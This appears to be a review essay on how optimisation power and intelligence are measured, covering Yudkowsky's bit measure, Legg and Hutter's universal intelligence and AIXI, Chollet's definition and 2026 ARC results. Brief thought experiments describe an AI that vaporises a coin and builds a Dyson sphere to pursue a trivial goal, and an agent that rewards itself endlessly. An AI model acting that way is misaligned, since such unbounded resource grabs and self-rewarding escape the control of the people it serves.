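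Yudkowsky replied that printing identical bits seems easy because we think of a short program for it with no apparent effort, so we don't count the work of inventing it. He asked Toby to imagine trying random strings on a black box that tests whether each one is a solution. Identical bits would then be harder to find than a song, because fewer strings pass the test. He concluded that the measure should not try to match our sense of what is impressive, which depends on how humans approach problems.

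Another reader objected that the black box changes the task. If it only accepts or rejects, Yudkowsky is right. But if it grades each string by how many neighbouring bits differ, a solver could go along the string, flip every bit after each position in turn, and keep each change that improves the grade. No method this simple would find a song. For the string, it would take about ten million tries, whereas blind guessing would take around 2^9,999,999.

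Shane Legg made the general point in the discussion under *Optimization* that a tiny target in an enormous space is trivial to find if the whole space slopes smoothly toward it. A larger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead elsewhere or there are none. Someone suggested converting difficult spaces into easy ones before comparing them. Legg answered that this is always possible, since one can list the options from best to worst, but that making the list requires solving the original problem.

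A reader of *How to measure optimisation power* compares two programs. One receives two numbers and has to find what to add to the first to get the second, which is just subtraction. The other receives a logical formula and has to find true or false values for its variables that make the whole formula true. No known method for this stays fast on every large formula. If both tasks are set up so that a random guess succeeds once in 2^20 tries, success at either one scores 20 bits. A pocket calculator therefore gets the same score as a program that could solve a vast range of important problems.

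Yudkowsky accepts that some spaces are easier to search than others. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he prefers to account for this by asking how hard it is to find an algorithm that searches the space well. A short program can print a string of identical bits, so finding an algorithm for that task takes little optimisation. He denies that a space has any absolute easiness apart from how it responds to random selection. For example, natural selection moves down a smooth slope in small steps, while a human can measure the steepness and curvature and leap ahead. This seems right, but it moves the difficulty elsewhere, because the observer now needs a baseline over algorithms as well as outcomes.

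Bits are therefore most useful for comparing systems on the same task with the same baseline. Even then, they measure only what a system achieved, not how it did so. A program can play provably perfect checkers from the standard opening position, and Yudkowsky regards it as the most powerful optimiser possible for that game, though perhaps not the most efficient. By the same reasoning, a chess endgame table connected to something that carries out its moves would get the highest possible score in the positions it covers, as would a perfect search program.

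### Measures that use utilities

A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. According to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, achieving the second best of three outcomes should intuitively count as more optimisation when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. Capturing this difference requires a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

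Yudkowsky uses utilities to score plans instead of outcomes. The observer calculates each plan's expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes, and then finds what fraction of all plans score at least as high as the one the system chose. An observer who understands the world less well than the system does will tend to underestimate the system. According to *Optimization*, the main sign of this is that the system's plans consistently turn out better than the observer expected.

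A variant in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* measures utility upward from the worst outcome. It takes the fraction of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and converts it to bits. If three outcomes are equally likely and have utilities of 0, 4 and 8, the best one supplies 8 of the total of 12, or two-thirds, so achieving it scores 0.58 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening should not change the score. But measured from the new worst point, the best outcome supplies 1,008 of 3,012, or about a third, and the score rises to 1.58 bits. The post warns that an addition like this can push the score arbitrarily low, but by this calculation it moves the score toward Yudkowsky's original measure.

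John Wentworth converts utilities into probabilities, so that raising expected utility is equivalent to making the world describable in fewer bits, on average, in a suitable code. The number of bits one action saves over another then equals its advantage in expected utility. But the scale of utilities is arbitrary, and doubling every utility would double the number of bits.

In *Optimisation Measures*, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) investigated whether any measure based on utilities could avoid such flaws. They wanted it to meet six formal conditions:

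- A very small change in the probabilities or utilities makes only a very small change in the score.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- If an agent chooses between two actions by tossing a weighted coin, its score is the weighted average of their scores.

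They added an informal seventh condition, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". By "interesting" they meant that it should offer insights that are hard to get directly from utility functions.

They proved that any measure meeting the six formal conditions is just expected utility on a particular scale, with its zero at the baseline. The condition about weighted coins forces the score to be an average of numbers assigned to the outcomes. Since the score must also rank all actions as expected utility does, a standard theorem of decision theory implies that those numbers are the original utilities, rescaled. One such measure divides the rise in expected utility by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. If the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best 10, an action that raises the average from 4 to 7 scores 0.3, which is reasonable but adds no information beyond expected utility.

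So the six formal conditions don't contradict one another, but the only measures that satisfy all six probably fail the seventh. Because nobody can prove that a measure is uninteresting, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call their result "moderately strong evidence".

Yudkowsky's measure breaks three of the conditions, and one of their examples shows how this could mislead a forecaster. Three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A cautious action always secures the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3 and a score of 0.58 bits. A gamble leads to the best or the worst outcome with equal probability, so its expected utility is 2, but it averages 0.79 bits. The measure therefore rates the worse choice as stronger optimisation. Doing nothing also gets a positive average score, 0.72 bits in this example, so a score this small is not evidence of optimisation.

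mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggest giving up the condition about weighted coins, using an idea from Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant's measure credits an agent with the smallest disturbance to the baseline probabilities that would have produced an equally good result. An agent that wins a game and breaks the furniture gets credit only for winning. The measure of disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard formula for how far one probability distribution lies from another. Raising the chance of winning a game from 50% to 90%, for example, scores 0.74 bits. The proposal meets the other five formal conditions, but it has a strange feature of its own. As the chance of winning approaches certainty, the score grows without limit, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives a certain win in the same game 1 bit.

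People disagree partly about what the measure is for. One reader compared getting a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. If the job pays more, any measure that rises with expected utility must score it higher, even though the robbery may be much harder. The reply was that perhaps only useful optimisation deserves credit. Both views are reasonable, but measuring how good a result is for the agent is different from measuring how hard it was to achieve. One doubt that mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel raise about their own project is that the search for a measure may need clear uses to guide it. Difficulty is the better guide to whether an agent could take control of something that others are guarding, while the gain in utility is more relevant to whether it would bother to.

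### From power to intelligence

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Besides optimisation power, this definition requires a system to use its resources well and to succeed in many kinds of situations.

Tyler pointed out that if a measure ignores time, resources and the number of attempts, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility. Under such a measure, a thief who tries all 10,000 combinations of a four-digit lock scores 13 bits, the same as one who works out the combination from the wear on the dials. Armstrong replied that real systems have deadlines. An AI that will be destroyed in a year unless it produces something gets no credit for a search that would take a century. Tyler answered that the same search would then get one score after ten minutes and another after ten years. Both points are fair, and together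 imply that a score belongs to a program running on particular hardware for a particular time, rather than to the program alone.

Natural selection has enormous optimisation power and works across many domains, since it shapes anything that affects how well organisms reproduce. It produced bees that build hives and beavers that build dams. But it must test each variation in real organisms. The biologist Cynthia Kenyon said that one graduate student can achieve in an hour what evolution couldn't in a billion years. Yudkowsky explains that the student reasons about whole classes of possibilities at once rather than imagining quadrillions of experiments. In his view, human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would have produced far better designs than biology has. A reader replied that evolution has also improved its own methods, for example through sexual reproduction. This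 makes evolution less wasteful than pure trial and error, though still far slower than an engineer.

Yudkowsky illustrates breadth with an asteroid and a tiger. A large asteroid on course for Earth could do immense damage, but it isn't steering toward anything. With enough warning, people could deflect it with a can of black paint, and it would do nothing to get back on course. A tiger resists interference much better. If its prey runs, it follows, and if the prey climbs a tree, it waits below. But it can do nothing about an armoured tank or poisoned meat, because it can't learn to deal with them.

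The same reader thought that people have their own poisoned meat, such as economic bubbles and the opaque mortgage securities that had just helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Yudkowsky answered that a person offered a bad security can at least understand what is happening and fight back, whereas the tiger has no idea what it is facing. The difference seems real but a matter of degree, since many buyers of those securities did not understand them either.

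The breadth of an agent's optimisation can matter more than a high score in bits. Deep Blue examined hundreds of millions of positions a second and beat Kasparov at chess. But if the rules had let Kasparov win by any means, he could have pushed the computer off the table. That takes very little optimisation, yet Deep Blue could not have prevented it, because its calculations covered only the chessboard. For the same reason, its strength at chess was no guide to whether it would try to get more processors.

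*Domain-limited optimization*, a note from the research group Dovetail, suggests that people could build very powerful optimisers safely by restricting them to a limited domain, where they might still be very useful. This is only a hypothesis. Deep Blue fits it, but chess is a clearly bounded domain, whereas the domain of a system that runs a company or does scientific research includes money, computers and people.

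The mathematical no-free-lunch theorems rule out a system that optimises well in all possible universes, most of which are too disordered to offer any patterns to learn. Even in our universe, humans are better at throwing spears than at writing computer programs. "Cross-domain" is therefore a matter of degree, and Yudkowsky's definition doesn't specify how to count domains or how to weigh success in one against failure in another.

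### Resources and Hanson's production function

Hanson's question of how intelligence differs from wealth and power is a good test of the definition. One reader suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since a person can buy a phone designed by clever engineers instead of designing one. Another imagined telling the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot would have far more optimisation power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. A third imagined two identical computers locked underground on the Moon, only one of which has enough energy to get out. Their programs are equally intelligent, but only the computer that can get out can have much effect on the future.

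Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. He was partly reacting to a senior AI researcher's suggestion of measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory input. Yudkowsky compared this to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write, when, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said, lines of code should be counted as a resource used. By Yudkowsky's standard, a system that needs twice the hardware to get the same result is less intelligent.

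Hanson thought that simply dividing by resources made little sense. He proposed a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on inputs. For a bakery, it might give the number of loaves for each combination of bakers, ovens and flour. For an AI, it would give performance on a task for each combination of system features and inputs such as computing time and memory. One could then ask how much performance improves when one input increases and the others stay the same. Hanson noted that researchers already study how people's output varies with IQ on different tasks. He admitted that even this is hard and he did not know how to extend it to arbitrary systems.

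In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky conceded that division was "a very naive method". He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he suspected that the 80-bit mind was much better designed. Comparing them with blind guessing suggests why. Forty bits correspond to about one chance in a trillion, so if each operation tested one random candidate, a trillion operations would be about enough to find a 40-bit result. Finding an 80-bit result this way would take roughly 600 billion times as many operations as the second mind used. Bits are logarithms, so dividing them by operations doesn't show this difference.

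But Yudkowsky did not think production functions solved the problem. He asked whether dividing a small gain in output by a small increase in input was much less naive than dividing the totals. Production theory also works best with interchangeable goods, such as loaves or hours of processor time. Information is different because a second copy of a file adds almost nothing to the value of the first. If someone writes an essay by drawing on a thousand memories, it is hard to say how much they used or produced.

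Economists normally compare different kinds of goods by their market prices. Yudkowsky objected that this relies on the judgment of hedge funds and other traders, so a society with foolish traders would get foolish valuations. Market prices also can't be used to measure how intelligent a whole economy is, since a smarter economy might set different prices.

Omohundro had suggested a way to value the resources inside an AI in terms of expected utility. It applies to an ideal system, which would divide its resources so that moving a little computing power from one task to another would not improve its results. But an observer can't assume a real system is ideal. If it would trade two units of processor time for one unit of memory, memory may be worth twice as much, or the system may be bad at using processors. Yudkowsky wanted a measure that could reveal a system's intelligence and goals without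 assuming either, and he asked economists how production theory could provide one.

He would settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. If it does better but also uses more, the ordering may leave the two unranked. A reader pointed out that nobody knew how the 40-bit mind would perform with two trillion operations, or the 80-bit mind with one trillion. This supports Hanson, because testing each mind with several amounts of computing would produce a simple production function, showing which mind does better at each amount and whether more computing still helps. For someone studying a particular AI system, such testing is the most practical idea from the exchange, and it doesn't require a single number for intelligence.

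A curve of this kind shows what more resources would do for a system, but not whether the system will seek them. Five years later, *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) made "returns on cognitive reinvestment" the key issue in whether AI might rapidly improve itself. These returns are what a system gains by investing in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. High returns would make it worthwhile to obtain extra computing power for an AI that could do so and had a use for better results, but would make no difference to a chess program that only outputs moves.

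Efficiency does not predict whether a system will keep acquiring resources either, because it measures how well the system uses resources, not how many it seeks. A more efficient system needs less computing time for any given result, but it also gets more from each extra hour, so efficiency could reduce its demand or increase it. A system with a low score could also seek a lot of resources. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a particular coin will not land heads the next time someone tosses it. The coin already has about a 50% chance of not landing heads, so the AI can never score more than about 1 bit. It might still vaporise the coin and then build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy, to power an endless search for evidence that the coin had survived.

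## Scoring an agent's problem-solving across many environments

Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence requires success across many domains, but it includes no rule for counting domains or weighing one against another. Legg and Hutter supply one with their measure, universal intelligence, which adds up the reward an agent would earn in every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight.

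### The formula, piece by piece

universal intelligence of π = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity in bits.

If Legg and Hutter built a goal into each agent, they could test that agent on only one goal. They also can't assume that an agent understands instructions. A dog, for example, doesn't learn a task very well by having it explained. So they do what animal trainers do and reward the behaviour they want. The agent always seeks reward, but one environment may give reward for winning at chess and another for getting out of a maze.

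When scores are sums of rewards, which agent scores higher can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another spends 80 rounds experimenting, earning 0.2 a round on average, then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the experimenter leads by 936 to 900. The usual solution is to discount later rewards by a fixed percentage per round, which limits how far ahead it is worth planning. At 5% a round, the limit is about 20 rounds. Legg and Hutter reject any fixed limit because, for any limit, some task requires planning further ahead. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

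They instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. For example, an environment might give a reward of at most 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Each environment then sets its own balance between early and late rewards, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

The formula covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. These environments can involve chance, as long as a computer can calculate the probabilities. They can't all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the weights would add up to infinity.

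Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests already reward people for following it. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four terms but has 58 as its fifth, and a person who answers 58 gets no mark.

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to guess, and the score should reward sensible guesses rather than lucky ones. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, giving the note to players who say yes. By the thirteenth round, any intelligent player will be saying yes every time, but the man shoots anyone who says yes in that round. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Averaging over many environments deals with such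 cases because a game with a hidden exception generally takes longer to describe than the same game without it, and so counts for less.

The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because a program usually has to spell it out in full. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the score, so an environment of 2 bits has a weight of 1/4 and one of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8.

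An environment can be complex without being difficult. It could have very intricate rules and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor is about how simple an explanation of the world is, not how easy it is to do well in it.

Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C. A specialist agent excels in C, and a generalist agent does fairly well in A and B.

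| Environment | Length | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores 0.1/4 + 0.1/8 + 1.0/32, or 0.069. The generalist scores 0.6/4 + 0.5/8 + 0.1/32, or 0.216. The specialist's perfect result in C adds only 0.031 to its score because C is the most complex of the three.

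### From random agents to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check that the formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit even the most obvious pattern. Deep Blue also scores very low. It plays chess superbly, but chess is a complex environment, and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other. A simple learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than both.

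Such a learner still misses easy rewards. If an environment rewards the agent only for doing something different from last time, the learner has to remember its previous action, so a second learner with a longer memory can do better. But the second learner still fails in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each round and climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the round after climbing earns sixteen times as much as resting. A third learner that looks two rounds ahead will climb. Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would score. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

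The weights give complex real-world environments almost no influence on an agent's score. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add less than 10^−300 to the score, and a program describing a company and its markets would surely be much longer. So in principle, one agent could run companies far better than another even if their scores matched to hundreds of decimal places. Legg and Hutter would answer that only an agent that learns well in general can get a very high score, and that such an agent would also do well in many complex environments. This is plausible for scores near the maximum, but it doesn't help to compare two ordinary systems.

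The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years before. AIXI starts by treating the weights as probabilities, so in the example above it would assign A twice the probability of B and eight times that of C. After each observation it updates these probabilities, considers every possible future course of events, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Universal intelligence is the average reward across environments under the same weights, and AIXI chooses its actions to maximise this average, so no agent can score higher.

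No computer can run AIXI. It would need the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, which no program can calculate in general, partly because there is no general way to tell whether a candidate program will ever finish. Even if there were, considering every possible future would take far too long. An agent's exact universal intelligence also depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it either, and Legg and Hutter present it as a definition rather than a test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern, which is useful even though people can check a sequence for many patterns but never for all of them.

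A practical test would have to use a sample of environments. Legg and Hutter suggest generating random programs, letting the agent interact with each one, and weighting the results by program length. They also suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that can be calculated, one that counts a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test had already used such a measure for letter puzzles. On its scale, continuing the series a, d, g, j (answer: m) has a complexity of 9, and filling the gap in a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _ (answer: g) has a complexity of 12. People who took the C-Test got intuitively reasonable results, but it tests only whether they can spot patterns, not how they act. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical version for agents that act, which they concede is "not straightforward".

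### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A chess-playing program would be very short in a language with a built-in command for playing chess. Kolmogorov complexity therefore needs a reference machine, the universal computer whose programs are used to measure how simple an environment is.

Suppose that on another reference machine the lengths of A, B and C are 5, 3 and 2 bits instead of 2, 3 and 5. The specialist now scores 0.1/32 + 0.1/8 + 1.0/4, or 0.266, and the generalist scores 0.6/32 + 0.5/8 + 0.1/4, or 0.106. The specialist now counts as more intelligent than the generalist, although neither agent has changed.

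Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Any universal machine can imitate any other given a suitable translation program, so changing machines can't lengthen any description by more than the length of that program. In the example, no length changes by more than 3 bits, so no weight changes by more than a factor of eight, but that was enough to reverse the ranking. With a 100-bit translation program, a weight could change by a factor of about 10^30. Legg and Hutter expected switching between simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and they found that their ranking of simple learners was not very sensitive to it either.

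Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a bad choice of machine can do serious harm to an agent that acts, and they describe their results as "entirely negative". They note that the choice does little harm to an agent that only predicts. It may cause extra mistakes at first, but their number is limited, because the agent sees the right answer each time and corrects itself. An agent that acts sees only the results of its own actions. If it starts out convinced that some action is disastrous, it may never try that action and so never discover its mistake.

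Leike and Hutter prove this using what they call a dogmatic prior, a prior being the set of probabilities an agent starts with. For any policy that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing", they consider an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward again once it departs. They show how to choose the prior's weights so that AIXI starts out thinking this environment very likely. With one choice of numbers, AIXI is about 95% sure that any departure will end all reward. Departing is then worth at most about 0.048, even if AIXI expects to earn the maximum of 1 otherwise. So AIXI follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.05 from doing so. Experience can't correct its belief, because while it follows the policy it sees the same things whether or not departing would end all reward.

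A dogmatic AIXI can perform worse than chance. Suppose the task is to predict a series of zeros and ones, with a reward for each correct answer, and the policy gets only every third answer right. AIXI will follow it and be right a third of the time, while tossing a coin would be right half the time. (If AIXI cared only about the next reward, it would succeed, because threats about the future would not affect it.)

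An agent's universal intelligence score therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference machine. If AIXI uses one machine and the score uses another, AIXI's score can be as close as we like to the lowest possible. We can also keep AIXI's machine fixed and choose the score's machine so that nearly all the weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's first action forfeits all reward and any other first action guarantees the maximum. And for any policy that a computer can follow, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent could.

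Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, so this standard cannot replace the weights in ranking agents by intelligence. If one policy does better than a second in some environment, they can construct another environment that rewards the second policy and punishes the first at a point where the two act differently.

These reference machines seem contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to define this by imagining a process that keeps switching from one machine to another and is more likely to make switches that need only short translation programs. If the process settled into a steady pattern, the machines it visited most often could count as the natural ones, but no such pattern exists. We could instead require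 short translation programs in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard one, though someone would then have to choose the standard machine. By Leike and Hutter's own estimates of the program lengths, this rule also seems too weak to exclude a machine that is dogmatic about a very simple policy.

Another approach is to change the agent. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp explores more than AIXI does, and its average performance approaches the best possible whatever the reference machine. To achieve this, it must sometimes take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It could also meet this standard by falling into a trap, where the best possible performance may be very poor. Extra exploration improves the learner but doesn't settle which reference machine to use for scoring it. It works better to restrict the environments to those where no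 mistake is permanent. An agent of AIXI's type then eventually performs as well as possible, provided it looks further and further ahead as time passes.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. Any average over environments still needs some weights, even without Occam's razor.

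Leike and Hutter's result shows that the formula can't exclude silly rankings by itself, though it doesn't show that ordinary reference machines produce them. The formula's rankings therefore depend partly on the choice of reference machine, which someone has to defend. The same is true of how the tests are weighted in any collection of tests for AI systems. Someone comparing two systems should therefore settle the weights before seeing the results, then check whether the ranking holds under other reasonable weights. It doesn't hold in the example with A, B and C, which is a good reason to report the three results separately.

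### What the definition leaves out on purpose

Legg and Hutter ignore an agent's inner workings because they care only about how well it performs in a wide range of environments. Consciousness, creativity and understanding count only if they affect performance. They even accept a gigantic table of ready-made answers as intelligent (a later section discusses this case). Leike and Hutter prove that a finite table can get as close as we like to AIXI's score. The table lists what AIXI would do in its first rounds, and after enough rounds the remaining reward is too small to matter.

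Legg and Hutter's definition also deliberately omits efficiency, which several AI researchers include in theirs. Ray Kurzweil, for example, defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter consider such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent is already subject to them and the definition needn't mention them. If they are not, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent because they used so much computation.

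They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They raise a similar objection to W. D. Smith's definition, which uses only problems that computers can solve reasonably quickly. If a breakthrough let agents solve harder problems too, those agents would surely be more intelligent.

This contradicts Yudkowsky's definition, which would rank the rat above the human if the rat used fewer resources for the same results. The example suggests that most people mean ability rather than efficiency when they call something intelligent. Legg and Hutter still call intelligence per unit of computation a key goal of AI research, but they treat it as a separate quantity. Their formula also rewards one kind of efficiency, because an agent that needs less experience to learn starts collecting reward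 sooner.

The omission matters when someone applies the definition to a real machine. In the formula, the agent and the environment take turns, so an agent scores the same even if it thinks for a century before each move. Real opponents don't wait, so a forecaster has to test the agent on its actual hardware and under its actual deadlines, as with the bit measure.

### Whose goals the score measures

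Universal intelligence and the bit measure differ most in where the goals come from. Yudkowsky's measure uses a preference ordering that belongs to the system or that an observer attributes to it. Legg and Hutter's agent has the same goal everywhere, to collect reward, and each environment determines what earns it. A high universal intelligence score therefore means that the agent can pursue many different goals when rewarded for doing so, but it doesn't show what the agent would pursue without reward.

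Legg and Hutter recognise that this arrangement is artificial. The universe doesn't provide rewards, and in people an internal process turns events into pleasure or pain. They think a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the world and rewards the agent. They would not give the agent full control of its rewards, because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward for ever, which they compare to taking drugs.

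The bit measure scores one outcome against a baseline, whereas universal intelligence is a weighted sum of expected reward over all environments. Deep Blue can therefore get a high bit score for a single game but has almost no universal intelligence. The size of the reward also matters in Legg and Hutter's formula, while bits depend only on which outcomes rank higher. Both measures depend on a distribution that the observer has to choose. For Yudkowsky it is the baseline over outcomes, and for Legg and Hutter it is the weights over environments, which depend on the choice of reference machine.

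Legg and Hutter's approach handles Hanson's question about wealth better. In their model, an agent's body, money and tools are all part of the environment, so the village idiot with the password to a fortune is an ordinary agent in an unusually favourable environment, and the password doesn't help him in the others. Computing power is an exception, because the model doesn't account for how much computation the agent uses.

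An agent's score is not enough to predict whether it will keep acquiring resources. One environment might reward the agent for every dollar it holds, and another might reward it only once, for finishing a task. An agent with a high score would hoard money in the first but have no reason to in the second. To predict its behaviour from the score, we would also need to know which of these environments resembles its real situation, or what its goal is.

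### Chollet's alternative

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet says he thinks that measuring performance, even on many tasks, can miss intelligence altogether. He divides Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence into two parts. "Achieving goals" is about skill, and "in a wide range of environments" is about generality, which in his view includes learning to handle tasks that nobody prepared the agent for. He finds the same division among the founders of AI. Marvin Minsky defined the field as making machines do what would require intelligence if people did it. John McCarthy, as Hernández-Orallo paraphrases him, wanted machines to do tasks they had never seen before. Chollet complains that researchers mostly measured skill at tasks such as board games and video games, and that this produced skilful systems with little ability to adapt.

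Chollet argues against scoring skill alone because developers can raise a system's skill as far as they like. They can build in knowledge of the task, which he calls priors, or supply unlimited practice, which he calls experience. A chess endgame table is an extreme case, because its perfect moves were all computed in advance.

Skill is good evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and the ability to learn chess is useful for learning many other things. The inference fails for a chess program, because the general ability belonged to the programmers. Chollet says that crediting the program with intelligence confuses the process of intelligence with the artefact it produces, like crediting a Toyota Corolla with its designer's abilities. He concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task consists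 of acquiring new skills across a broad range.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. A system is more intelligent if it reaches a given level of skill with less built-in knowledge and less experience. The definition also accounts for the range of tasks and how far each one differs from what the system has encountered before. Suppose two programs learn to win 80% of their games at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 practice games and the other after 5 million. They are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by this definition, unless its developers had built in a good strategy for similar games.

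Universal intelligence would also score the faster learner higher, since that program starts winning sooner, but it would give full credit for a built-in strategy. To measure efficiency, Yudkowsky divides by resources such as computing time. Chollet's main definition instead concerns efficiency in using knowledge and practice, and he discusses efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk separately.

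*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, grants that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. The doubt seems justified. An experienced doctor with a vast store of knowledge may learn new skills more slowly than a bright student, and most people would not call her less intelligent for that. Whether skill or learning efficiency better predicts an AI's behaviour depends on the circumstances. In a familiar situation, skill determines what the system can do, however its developers produced that skill. If somebody blocks its usual methods, its ability to learn new ones becomes more important.

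### The ARC tests in late 2026

Chollet built a test on these ideas, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only basic knowledge that humans have from birth or soon after, such as the idea of an object, so that specialist knowledge gives no advantage. The ARC Prize Foundation now runs the tests and an annual competition.

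AI systems improved a lot on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, within about a year. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people could solve all of its puzzles without training, but the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in December 2026, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, and that three other teams passed 85%.

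ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, comes closer to Legg and Hutter's idea because the agent has to act. Its tasks resemble simple video games, with no stated rules or goal. ARC Prize keeps some of them hidden so that nobody can memorise them. Early on, The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the December results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Foundation's standard comparison with 81.2%.

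These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the alternative provider adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example from July of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

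Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits OpenAI's own harness for a similar jump in September, when GPT-6 Astra used it to reach 99.9%. It may be more accurate to treat a model with a good memory and the same model without one as different systems. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the score from the harness most like a product's own is better for judging that product.

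Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry that learns during a game. It scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using a single graphics processor for nine hours, with no internet access. The system tries a few actions at a time to test hypotheses about the rules, then saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code in files it can consult later. Nobody trained the underlying model on the test games, so whatever the system learned about them had to come from playing.

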